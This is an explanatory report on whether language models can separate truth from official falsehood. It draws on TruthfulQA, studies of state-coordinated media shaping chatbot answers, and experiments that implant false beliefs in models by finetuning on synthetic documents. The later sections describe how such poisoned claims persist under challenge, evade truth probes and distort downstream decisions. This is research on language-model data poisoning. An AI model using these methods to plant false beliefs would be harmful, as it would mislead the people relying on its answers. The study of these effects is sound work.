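# Can AI Tell Truth from Falsehood in an Untrustworthy Information Environment?

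## The argument and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next, and can then answer questions in ordinary prose. People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, about things they once looked up in a newspaper or an encyclopedia. On some subjects, such as a country's economy or its wars, much of the available writing originates with an authority that has a stake in the matter. This leads to the argument that AI systems cannot tell truth from official falsehood, because they learn from what people write and people often cannot tell the two apart themselves.

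An *information environment* is all the text, data and reports about a subject that a person or a machine can access. An *official falsehood* is a false claim that an authority issues or enforces while influencing what others publish. The issuer of an ordinary false press release lacks that influence, so rivals and reporters are free to contradict the claim.

This report uses an invented example throughout. A ministry of agriculture reports a grain harvest of 10 million tonnes, but the true figure is 6 million. The newspapers print the ministry's number.

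### The four premises

- **P1:** People in a lying environment cannot reliably tell truth from official falsehood.
- **P2:** AI systems learn from text that such people produced.
- **P3:** A learner cannot separate true from false better than its sources do.
- **P4:** A system cannot detect a falsehood that it cannot verify.
- **Conclusion:** The outputs of AI systems on such matters are unreliable.

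The first three premises concern learning. If the newspapers are wrong about the harvest, and a learner can do no better than the newspapers, the learner will be wrong too. P4 rules out the possibility that a system that had absorbed the ministry's number might still notice something wrong with that number.

### Published versions

P3 is the oldest part of the argument, in the form of the programmer's proverb "garbage in, garbage out", which means that bad data give bad results, however good the program is. The phrase's origin is disputed, according to EBSCO's *Garbage in, garbage out (GIGO)*, but the idea is often traced to Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines in nineteenth-century Britain. Babbage recalled that people (members of Parliament, in the version given by University of St Andrews' *Charles Babbage*) had twice asked him whether the machine would produce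 right answers from wrong figures, and that he could not imagine what confusion lay behind the question.

*Pray-Mister-Babbage problems* (2018), a blog post, points out that in his next, less famous paragraph, Babbage described an engine that would still get the next calculation right if someone turned its number wheels to other digits in the middle of a job. The post describes this as an early hint of error-correcting codes, which store data with enough redundancy to repair damage. This exception is narrow, because the engine must first have received the right question. Still, it puts a condition on P3, because garbage in one place does less harm where good information survives in another.

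Peter Greene, a long-time schoolteacher, applies the proverb to chatbots in Curmudgucation's *AI Does Not Know The Truth*. His example is a computer that keeps using 3.26 for pi because somebody typed it in. Pi is an awkward choice because a machine can compute it for itself. A figure that can't be computed, such as the size of last year's harvest, would make his point better.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) raise a more careful doubt about text itself in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They point out that a likely sentence need not be correct. "Pigs fly" may appear often in print. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" look almost the same as strings of words, and a study they cite found that two early models did not reliably distinguish such pairs. Whether "the sun is shining" is true depends on where and when somebody says it, which the text does not record.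 A model may also present a majority opinion as a fact. Weidinger and colleagues infer that larger models will not fully solve the problem, but they say it is "not clear" whether patterns in text can settle what is true. The question was therefore still open in 2021, and their argument is far from a proof of P3. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) even reports controlled experiments in which models learned to separate true equations from false ones, provided that the training text contained a recognisably truthful kind of author.

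*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) goes much further than Weidinger and colleagues. It argues that truth is not a relevant criterion for a language model's output and cannot easily become one, because the output is a variation on a statistical average of the input text. That does not settle the matter, because chatbots do better on Einstein's birthday than on the harvest. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe that large models seldom err on facts that many texts mention, such as Einstein's birthday, their own example. A railway timetable has no notion of truth either, but people use it to catch trains. Its accuracy depends on how the times got onto the page, and the same question arises for a language model.

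### How a model gets its information

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage. The model works through a *training corpus*, the body of text from which it learns, and adjusts itself to predict the next piece of text better. If most sentences about the harvest end in "10 million tonnes", a model that predicts that figure will score better than one that predicts "6 million tonnes". *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of how far models repeat human misconceptions, calls this an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that is highly likely given the model's training text. Larger models fit their corpus more closely, so making a model larger does not by itself solve the problem.

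A model can also produce falsehoods that nobody wrote. Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, show that ordinary pretraining leads to some errors even when every sentence in the corpus is true. If one uses a model's own probabilities to sort a test set of half valid statements and half errors, the rate at which the model generates errors will be at least roughly twice the rate at which it sorts wrongly. Errors are especially hard to avoid for facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to invent answers for at least 20% of them.

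One model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday, gave three different wrong dates. These are *scattered errors*, mistakes that differ between sources or attempts, so that no single wrong answer gets much support. Anyone who compares the three dates can see that something is wrong. The harvest figure is a *coordinated error*, in which the same wrong answer repeats because the sources share an origin, an order or an incentive. If five newspapers had each sent a reporter into the fields and come back with estimates of 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7 million tonnes, four would be wrong, but the average of 6 million would be exactly right. If all five copy the ministry instead, their average is 10 million, and readers see no disagreement that might make them suspicious.

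*Post-training* is later training that shapes how the model answers, through worked examples, ratings or rewards. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces some of the errors that models copy from their corpus, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A model can therefore be more accurate than its corpus, but only if the people who rate its answers or write the examples are better informed than the corpus. A rater who has read only the newspapers will mark 10 million as correct and 6 million as a mistake. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) describe a related political risk in *Truthful AI*. They propose institutions that would judge whether AI systems make true statements, and they worry that political interests could capture those institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda.

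*Retrieval* means looking up documents when a question arrives and answering from them. It can supply information the corpus lacked, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced invented answers. They add that a model that gets no credit for "I don't know" still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing. A search about the harvest may well find the ministry's website and the newspapers. Evans and colleagues suggest retrieval from trusted sources as one way to make systems more truthful, but in most countries the trusted source for a national harvest is the ministry.

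The company that runs a chatbot can also add standing instructions before every question. Greene suspects that Elon Musk's company xAI did this with its chatbot Grok, which for a time brought up the supposed persecution of white South Africans unprompted. He considers an order from the company's leadership the most obvious explanation but does not claim to have proof. A falsehood introduced through instructions needs no support in the training corpus, while one introduced through pretraining must be repeated many times. How much state media shift models' answers has to be measured.

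### Errors, lies, propaganda and omissions

An *error* is a false statement that nobody intended, as when a clerk copies 6.0 as 6.9. A *lie* is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. *Propaganda* is material that an authority or a movement spreads to persuade the public of a view. It can consist entirely of true sentences, as when a newspaper fills its front pages for a week with stories about the one province with a record crop. An *omission* leaves information out, as when a ministry stops publishing harvest figures.

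The same sentence can belong under two of these headings. "The harvest was 10 million tonnes" is a lie in the ministry's release and an error in a newspaper whose editor believes the release. Evans and colleagues distinguish honest speakers, who say only what they believe, from truthful speakers, who say only what is true. By these definitions, the editor is honest but not truthful.

Whether a chatbot can lie is disputed. *AI Narrative Breakdown* argues that it cannot, and attributes the interests, and possibly the knowledge of the truth, to the organisation that deploys the system. Evans and colleagues keep the word but drop the requirement of intent. They define an AI "lie" as a falsehood that some selection process favoured because it benefits the speaker, with little or no weight given to truth. The dispute matters little to someone who wants to know the size of the harvest, because the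 answer "10 million" misleads them just as badly without intent.

P4 does not cover omission. When the ministry has published nothing, there is no false sentence to detect, and even an entirely true corpus could leave the harvest unknown.

### Three ambiguous words

If "people" in P1 means everyone, the harvest case refutes P1. The officials who changed the number know it is false, and some farm managers and railway clerks must have a fair idea that it is. If "people" means most people, P1 is plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* reports evidence from social psychology that people are not very good at telling when a particular statement is false, although it also cites empirical work to the contrary. But this weaker version of P1 makes P2 less damaging, because the minority who know better also write, and some of their letters, memoirs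 and trade reports may end up in the corpus.

"Unreliable", in the conclusion, could cover every topic or only those that the authority controls. The premises support at most the second reading. A ministry that inflates harvest figures has no motive to falsify the boiling point of water or the rules of chess, so a model trained on that country's text could be excellent on both. Unreliable answers can also be true, because some official figures are accurate. A model that repeats all the official figures will sometimes be right, but nothing in its answers will show when.

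"Detect" is the term whose ambiguity matters most. It can mean knowing that a claim is false, or knowing what is true instead. Suppose the state quietly buys large amounts of grain abroad in a year of supposed plenty. Someone who learns of the purchases has good reason to doubt the ministry's figure of 10 million, but can't work out from the purchases alone that the true figure is 6 million. They could be nearly certain that the ministry's number is wrong and still have only a vague idea of the right one.

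### Verification and testimony

*Verification* is checking a claim against the fact itself, by observation, measurement or proof. For the harvest, that means weighing the grain. *Indirect detection* is concluding that a claim is probably false because it conflicts with other evidence, without checking the fact. The foreign purchases make this possible for the harvest claim, and outsiders have sometimes exposed false official figures this way. P4 is true by definition if "detect" means "verify", but if "detect" includes indirect detection, P4 is a substantial claim and may well be false.

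Language models can verify a few things by reasoning, such as the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, but they can't work out the size of a harvest that way. When Kalai and colleagues asked for the number of Ds, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

Hardly any people have weighed the grain either. Most of what anyone knows comes from what other people say, which philosophers call *testimony*. The University of Edinburgh's *Should you believe what you hear?* (2024), a handout for beginners in philosophy, gives distant historical events as an example of what nobody could find out alone. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that most philosophers consider testimony an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only way we could know as much as we think we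 do. If P4 required verification, it would therefore count against people as well as machines, since nobody alive could detect a falsehood about Napoleon.

Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe testimony. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that witnesses must earn our trust through experience. In his discussion of miracles, reprinted in LOUIS's *Biography of David Hume*, he argues that we trust witnesses only because we have found that reports usually match the facts. He also says we have grounds for suspicion when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. These are all means of indirect detection, but several fail when sources coordinate. In the harvest case, there are plenty of newspapers, they agree, and none hesitates. The remaining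 ground for suspicion is interest, since the ministry is reporting on its own success.

Hume also thought that the more unusual a reported fact is, the less a hearer should believe the report. If the country had never brought in more than 7 million tonnes, a figure of 10 million would need better support than a figure of 6.5 million. This rule can lead to a false conclusion, as in Hume's own example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned well, even though the accounts were true.

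Thomas Reid, another Scottish philosopher of the period, thought that people naturally trust what others tell them. *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* quotes a 1764 passage in which he describes a natural propensity to speak the truth, which operates even in the greatest liars, and a corresponding propensity to believe what others say. The propensity to believe is unlimited in children, and people learn to resist it as they grow up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reid's modern followers say that a hearer may believe a statement unless there is some undefeated reason to think it false or unlikely. Opponents reply that this licenses belief in any random blogger. The difficulty for Hume's side is that I may need Bill's word to check Alice's, and Carly's to check Bill's, and no one has the time to confirm very much in person.

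The two views end up closer on the ministry's grain figure than they begin. A follower of Reid believes the figure of 10 million at first, but stops after learning that the ministry fires editors who print other numbers. A follower of Hume asks for the ministry's track record before believing anything it says. Both need some evidence besides the number, though they don't have to weigh the grain themselves.

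A model that has learned only from text faces Hume's difficulty in an extreme form. A person in that country has at least stood in a bread queue, whereas the model has only many repetitions of the ministry's figure and the reports of people who queued, if any of them wrote about it and the text survived.

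## How falsehoods in training text reach a model's answers

Repetition matters because pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts its training text. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every word that could come next, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came. Suppose that 95 of every 100 sentences about the harvest repeat the ministry's false figure of 10 million tonnes, and that 5, perhaps from an émigré newspaper, give the true figure of 6 million. A model that puts 95% on the false figure and 5% on the true one has an average penalty of about 0.20. A model that swaps the two probabilities has an average penalty of about 2.85, some fourteen times as high. Training moves the model towards the lower penalty, which depends on how often each figure appears in the text, not on the size of the actual harvest.

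Because of the émigré newspaper, the model with the lowest penalty still assigns a 5% probability to 6 million. A chatbot that always gave its most probable answer would never give that figure.

The weakest version of P2 is hard to deny, because some of the people whose writing ends up in a training corpus live under governments that lie. We need evidence to establish whether enough official text gets in to change a model's answers, and how persistent a falsehood is once the model has learned it.

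### The first benchmark and its later scores

In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans built *TruthfulQA*, the first benchmark for imitative falsehoods, from 817 questions. They selected 437 of these by discarding questions that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, reliably got right, and wrote the other 380 without testing them first. "No comment" counted as truthful because it asserts nothing false. Even so, GPT-3 was truthful on at most 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access and about two minutes per question. GPT-3's answers were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person.

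Within a family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 produced a remark about mirrors reflecting light, while the largest gave the answer as seven years of bad luck. This could be because larger models copy their training text more closely, but odd phrasing in the questions might also have caused their errors. Lin, Hilton and Evans therefore wrote control questions with the same sentence structure but no misconception behind them. Larger models did better on those, which supports the copying explanation. Larger models also make fewer of the mistakes that come from learning too little, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for 1,241 times 123 (the product is 152,643), which it did not learn from its training text.

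It is hard to say how much models have improved since. Newer models that Lin, Hilton and Evans list in an appendix did better than GPT-3 but remained far below the human score. Later results often come from a flawed multiple-choice version of the test. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on this version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-choice version. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they report that models scored about the same on both versions, and infer that models had not significantly exploited the flaw.

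Surface features of the answers in the new version may also reveal which one is true. *Judging by the cover*, a 2026 project, gave a basic statistical classifier six such features, including each answer's length and number of negations. Without the question, the classifier picked the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of that improvement came from the negation count, presumably because the true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens. The classifier's score is higher than those of 16 of the 18 models on a public leaderboard from September 2026. The comparison is loose, since the models had to answer questions and the classifier did not, but it makes a score in the sixties hard to interpret. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, an entry in a Stanford collection of test results, still lists the original multiple-choice test as unsaturated,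 based on 150 models from an older leaderboard.

Even a perfect score on TruthfulQA would be little evidence that a model can answer correctly about the harvest. The benchmark mostly covers folk beliefs, which reliable public sources usually contradict, whereas the ministry can keep such sources on the harvest out of print. Scores also vary by language. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues translated the benchmark into four other languages and found that 12 open models did best in English and worst in Basque. A ministry of agriculture may well publish in a language whose share of the web is closer to Basque's than to English's.

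### State media in the corpus

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues use six studies, five of them on China, to trace how government control of the media affects chatbots. The team assembled 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this material "state-coordinated media" because they consider the word "propaganda" too politically charged.

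Researchers searched for copies of state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, an open corpus of web pages similar to what AI companies are likely to use. Of its roughly 190 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million, or 1.64%, shared long sequences of words with the articles. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather stayed near the overall rate.

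Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only counts Wikipedia text from a single site. When the team searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large.

Where the copies appeared matters at least as much as how many there were. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a company that dropped every official site from its corpus would keep most of the official text. In the harvest example, the ministry's figure would appear on cooking forums and in school essays without any sign of its source.

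AI companies do not publish their training data, so the team tested indirectly whether commercial models had been trained on state-coordinated media. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of that media and checked whether the models could supply the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The state media phrases were also less predictable by a standard measure, so they were probably in the training data.

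To test whether this text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave further training to Llama 2 13B, an openly available model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles on similar topics from the same state-controlled press, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked at the end of training whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country, while the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes.

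The most useful comparison in this experiment is between scripted and unscripted news. The two sets of articles matched in topic and date, and the same government controlled both, so something about the scripted wording itself made a difference. The experiment only loosely resembles commercial training. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese articles last, and text from late in training tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely their procedure matches what companies do.

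The effect was strongest in Chinese, although some of it carried over to English and to Japanese, whose writing system overlaps with Chinese. This suggested a test for commercial models, whose training outsiders cannot alter. If state media had influenced them, the same question about China should get a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared such pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, translated into a common language to hide which language each was originally in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable in 75.3% of cases. For questions unrelated to China the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing, so the Chinese answers were not more favourable in general.

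When language models were the judges, the figure for questions about China rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for the more capable GPT-4o, and from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. As in the broken mirror example, the bigger models followed the corpus more closely. In several models the tilt extended to Russia and North Korea, but not to Britain or the United States. It also appeared with questions typed by real users.

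The sixth study covers 37 countries, from Turkmenistan to Norway, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in its national language and in English. The lower a country scored for press freedom, the more often the models answered more favourably in its language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly less favourable in the national language. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages.

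Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be greatest when it publishes in bulk, words its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the corpus and rarely used elsewhere. Official statistics fit the second condition especially well, because a newspaper that might paraphrase a minister's speech still prints the harvest figure exactly.

### Favourable answers and false answers

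All six studies concern official text or favourable answers, and none measures whether an answer is false. Whether a description of a government is kind or harsh doesn't determine whether it is accurate, and whether a country counts as a democracy depends partly on definitions, unlike a harvest figure of 10 million tonnes. True statements can also reach a model's answers by the route these studies describe. A ministry that reported its harvests honestly would benefit from the same repetition. In a supplementary study of childhood and other vaccine schedules across more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found strong signs that public health agencies influence models too.

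The language gap could have other explanations. People who write in Chinese might on average think better of China's government than people who write in English, with no script involved. The Llama 2 experiment counts against this being the full explanation, but it tested only one small model. In the comparison of countries, critics in unfree places may have kept quiet. That would still be an effect of state control, but it would work by removing criticism from the corpus instead of adding praise, and a search for copied articles could not detect it. Waight and colleagues concede that no single piece of their evidence is decisive, but argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any rival explanation. That seems right, although the size of the effect in any particular commercial model is unknown.

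The models are also old. The team ran most of its audits between late 2023 and early 2025, and AI companies have since replaced all the models involved. The team has repeated several of the studies on newer models. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, covers ten models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state-coordinated phrases than the older ones did. Some of that increase may come from changes in method. The new models could write up to 256 tokens (word fragments), compared with 64 for the old ones, and the scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply has more chances to match. The new models also received an explicit instruction to continue the text without comment.

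The result for countries does not depend on phrase matching. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* describes a repeat of that study with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. The less open a country's media, the more often the answers in its language favoured those in power. The effect on favourability has therefore persisted across several generations of models.

### How firmly a model holds a false claim

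A model could repeat an official phrase and still reason as if it were false, much as an official might recite a false harvest figure in public and order emergency grain in private. To test whether falsehoods learned in training also affect a model's reasoning, researchers need to know exactly which false claims it has learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility.

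| Grade | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the corpus |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Some reports in the corpus |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | General knowledge, on inspection |
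| Blatant errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of introducing a claim: instructions at the start of the conversation, direct edits to the model's internal numbers, and further training on documents that treat the claim as true. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, a later and larger relative of the model that Waight and colleagues trained. Slocum and colleagues define a model's "belief" in a claim as the measurable extent to which the model applies the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

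The direct edits mostly failed. Training on documents worked well on all three counts, except with the blatant errors. One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how far such claims spread, the team gave the model tasks that depended on the claim but were not about it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that had learned a false claim from documents generally used it in these tasks. The false law of gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models that had only received instructions did about as well on these tasks, so spreading to related tasks does not by itself show that a claim is deeply ingrained.

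The two methods gave different results when the models were challenged. The team told each model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four rounds, pointing out contradictions. Models given the claim only in their instructions often abandoned it, while those that had learned it from documents mostly kept it. Some of the latter tried to persuade Claude 4 Sonnet with supporting details from their training.

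Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the rate of false answers in tests with Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before answering. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning mentioned 350°F and described it as common advice, but the model still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little practice in questioning what they have learned. If so, future models might do better, but larger models in these tests held the false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

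The team examined internal representations with probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers inside a model as it processes a sentence. They trained the probes on ordinary general knowledge to tell true sentences from false ones, then applied them to the new claims. Except for the most blatant errors, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the truth it had replaced as false.

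A stricter test gave a more mixed result. Slocum and colleagues taught 20 false claims and 20 true ones to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained new probes to find any consistent difference between true statements and taught falsehoods. The probes could pick out most of the false claims, but they failed on every claim about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and on three of the five about earlier events. A probe's success does not show that the model in some sense rejects the claim, because the probe may be responding to a quirk of the training documents. For example, the documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, which may have helped the probes.

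In one variation, every training document began with a notice that it was false, and in another the notice also listed the false statements. These notices weakened the blatant errors but, surprisingly, had little or no effect on the more plausible claims. Yet when asked directly whether such a document was trustworthy, a model easily recognised that it was false. Whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones, or none also made little difference. When the training instead consisted of conversations in which the model had instructions to pretend that a claim was true, the claim disappeared completely once those instructions were gone.

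The result about warnings suggests that rebuttals in the corpus may not protect a model. If the émigré newspaper prints "the ministry falsely claims that the harvest was 10 million tonnes", the sentence still contains the ministry's figure. However, the result may not apply to real rebuttals. Slocum and colleagues put their warnings on documents that otherwise argued for the claim, while a real rebuttal argues against it and gives a different figure. Their documents also all agreed with one another, and a model that learns from contradictory answers may behave quite differently.

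### Why plausibility matters

The plausibility of the claims made more difference than anything else about them. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still find the mistake in a text stating the law when the team asked it to. Models failed to find the mistake for most of the more plausible claims.

Slocum and colleagues also tried to predict which claims would take hold. The original model's ratings of how plausible each claim was were a weak guide. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question was a much better predictor, accounting for close to 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. So a claim takes hold more easily when it fits what the model has already learned, regardless of how plausible the model rates it.

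This makes a plausible false harvest figure hard for a model to detect. A claim of 400 million tonnes would conflict with the country's farmland, railways and population, and would probably be as fragile as the inverse cube law. But a ministry that wants its citizens to believe a figure will choose one like 10 million, which is high but conceivable. No law of nature rules it out, and the model can't derive the right figure from the rest of its training data.

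An authority can also make a false claim more plausible by controlling related text. Suppose the transport ministry adjusts its freight figures to match a false harvest figure of 10 million tonnes, and the statistics office does the same with flour production. The three figures would then be consistent in the model's training text. The gravity example is reassuring only because no government has rewritten the rest of physics to match the false claim. If the authority left the freight figures alone, they would conflict with the harvest claim, though the model might not use that conflict.

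### From answers to decisions

People also use chatbots for advice, summaries and plans, where a false fact may affect the response without being stated in it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a model's answer to a direct question predicts how it responds in such cases. They trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as the claim that Berlin is the capital of France, and trained matching copies on the same number of true statements.

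They then used the models in a guessing game. A board shows eight cities, including the capital of a given country. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is one of four named cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. The program's rule never changes, and the game did not appear in the training text, so any difference in the picks must come from the model's answers.

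In direct comparisons between the true capital and the false one, the models trained on falsehoods preferred the false one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, however, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with these models than with the truthfully trained copies. Llama 3.1 8B trained on falsehoods preferred the false capital in 99.4% of direct comparisons, but in the game the program picked it 2.8% of the time with this model and 1.1% with the truthful copy.

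The game went worse than those small increases suggest. With Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, the program found the right capital 88.1% of the time after truthful training and 61.7% after false training. The false capital accounted for only 10.3 of the 26.4 points lost. In most of the other failures, the program picked a city that was neither the true capital nor the false one. Some of the model's answers fitted Paris and others fitted Berlin, so the city that best matched the mixture could be Madrid. Someone planning grain imports could have the same problem. If a model gave a total that fitted a harvest of 10 million tonnes and provincial stocks that fitted 6 million, the plan might suit neither harvest.

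Even when a model answered a direct question correctly, it could still pick the false answer in a game. At a lower dose of false statements, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Its pick changed from the true capital to the false one in 18 games, and 12 of those games involved these 15 cases.

The small effect on decisions seems at odds with Slocum and colleagues' finding that false claims spread widely into related tasks. Plausibility may explain part of the difference. That Berlin is the capital of France is a blatant falsehood, and Slocum and colleagues found that models held blatant falsehoods least firmly. They also taught their claims through detailed documents with background and consequences, while Tian and Rizoiu used bare statements. In addition, the game's pick can stay the same when one of the seven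 answers is wrong. The two papers differ in too many ways to determine what caused the difference, but it would be rash to treat 1.7 to 14.4 points as the typical effect of a plausible but false official figure.

Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used a more plausible falsehood. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said that 183 people had faced legal action, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the false posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. They then used twelve requests, ten of which did not mention arson, to ask for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected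 posts and 1 after neutral text.

Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. A checker who searched for 183 would have missed more than half of these false answers. To see whether the number or the wording was responsible, Tian and Rizoiu varied them separately. Models trained on text that used the phrase "arrests for arson" asserted such arrests in 58.3% of answers, even when the text gave the correct number, 24. Models trained on text that gave 183 but described the legal charges accurately never asserted such arrests. The samples are small and come from one story and one model, but two human annotators who did not know how each model had been trained agreed completely on these labels.

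A model might stop reproducing the false harvest figure of 10 million but still describe the year as a record one. A test of the tonnage alone would miss the remaining falsehood.

Correcting a falsehood later may not undo all the damage. Tian and Rizoiu replaced true statements about capitals with false ones, then trained the model on the truth. The model then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program found the right city in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than picking at random from eight cards. With a copy of the model that had never seen the false statements, the same corrective training led to the right city in 88.4% of games. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, corrective training restored most of the ability, and the program was right in 82.7% of games. These figures come from a few runs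 and may not hold exactly for other models. If the difference does hold, it matters a good deal whether the émigré newspaper was in the corpus from the start, even if the company later trains its model on the true size of the harvest.

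## When agreement among sources is evidence of truth

A learner that has many documents but cannot check a fact directly can still count how many of them agree. If 95 sentences put the harvest at 10 million tonnes and 5 put it at 6 million, the count favours the ministry's figure of 10 million. Sometimes this count is very strong evidence, and then P3 fails, because the learner can be right far more often than any of its sources.

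### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known result about counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it for a group that chooses between two possible answers by majority vote. Each member must have the same probability of being right, and that probability must be above one half. The members must also be independent, so that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty.

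Suppose 101 independent sources report whether the harvest exceeded 8 million tonnes, and each is right with probability 0.6. On average, about 61 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

If each source is right 40% of the time, the same arithmetic makes the majority right about 2% of the time. If 100 of the sources copy the remaining one, the majority is right only as often as that one source, which is 60% of the time at the original accuracy. The vote is then always unanimous, which looks more convincing than a 61-to-40 vote among independent sources but is much weaker evidence.

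Sources can fail to be independent even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but does not remove what they have in common, such as the same witness reports or habits of thought. Similarly, two newspaper editors who have never met may both have read the same ministry press release.

One can try to repair the theorem by requiring independence only among cases where these common causes are the same. Among the cases where the ministry lies in its press release, for example, knowing that one editor is wrong may not help us predict whether another is. But most editors are wrong in those cases, so the requirement that each is more likely right than wrong fails. The entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and concludes that larger groups can be more reliable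 even though huge groups are not infallible.

Suppose that on 80% of subjects no authority interferes, and each source is right with probability 0.6. On the other 20%, an authority misleads all the sources, and each is right with probability only 0.4. A single source is then right on 56% of all subjects, and the majority of 101 sources is right on about 79%. Someone who checked the majority's overall record would have good reason to trust it, even though it is wrong about 98% of the time on the subjects where the authority interferes. Adding more sources raises that error rate.

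### Two witnesses with the same story

Agreement on a harvest figure is more informative than agreement on a yes-or-no answer, because a figure can be wrong in many more ways. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis described this effect in 1946, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. He imagined rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A false witness has many stories to choose from, so two false witnesses will seldom choose the same one.

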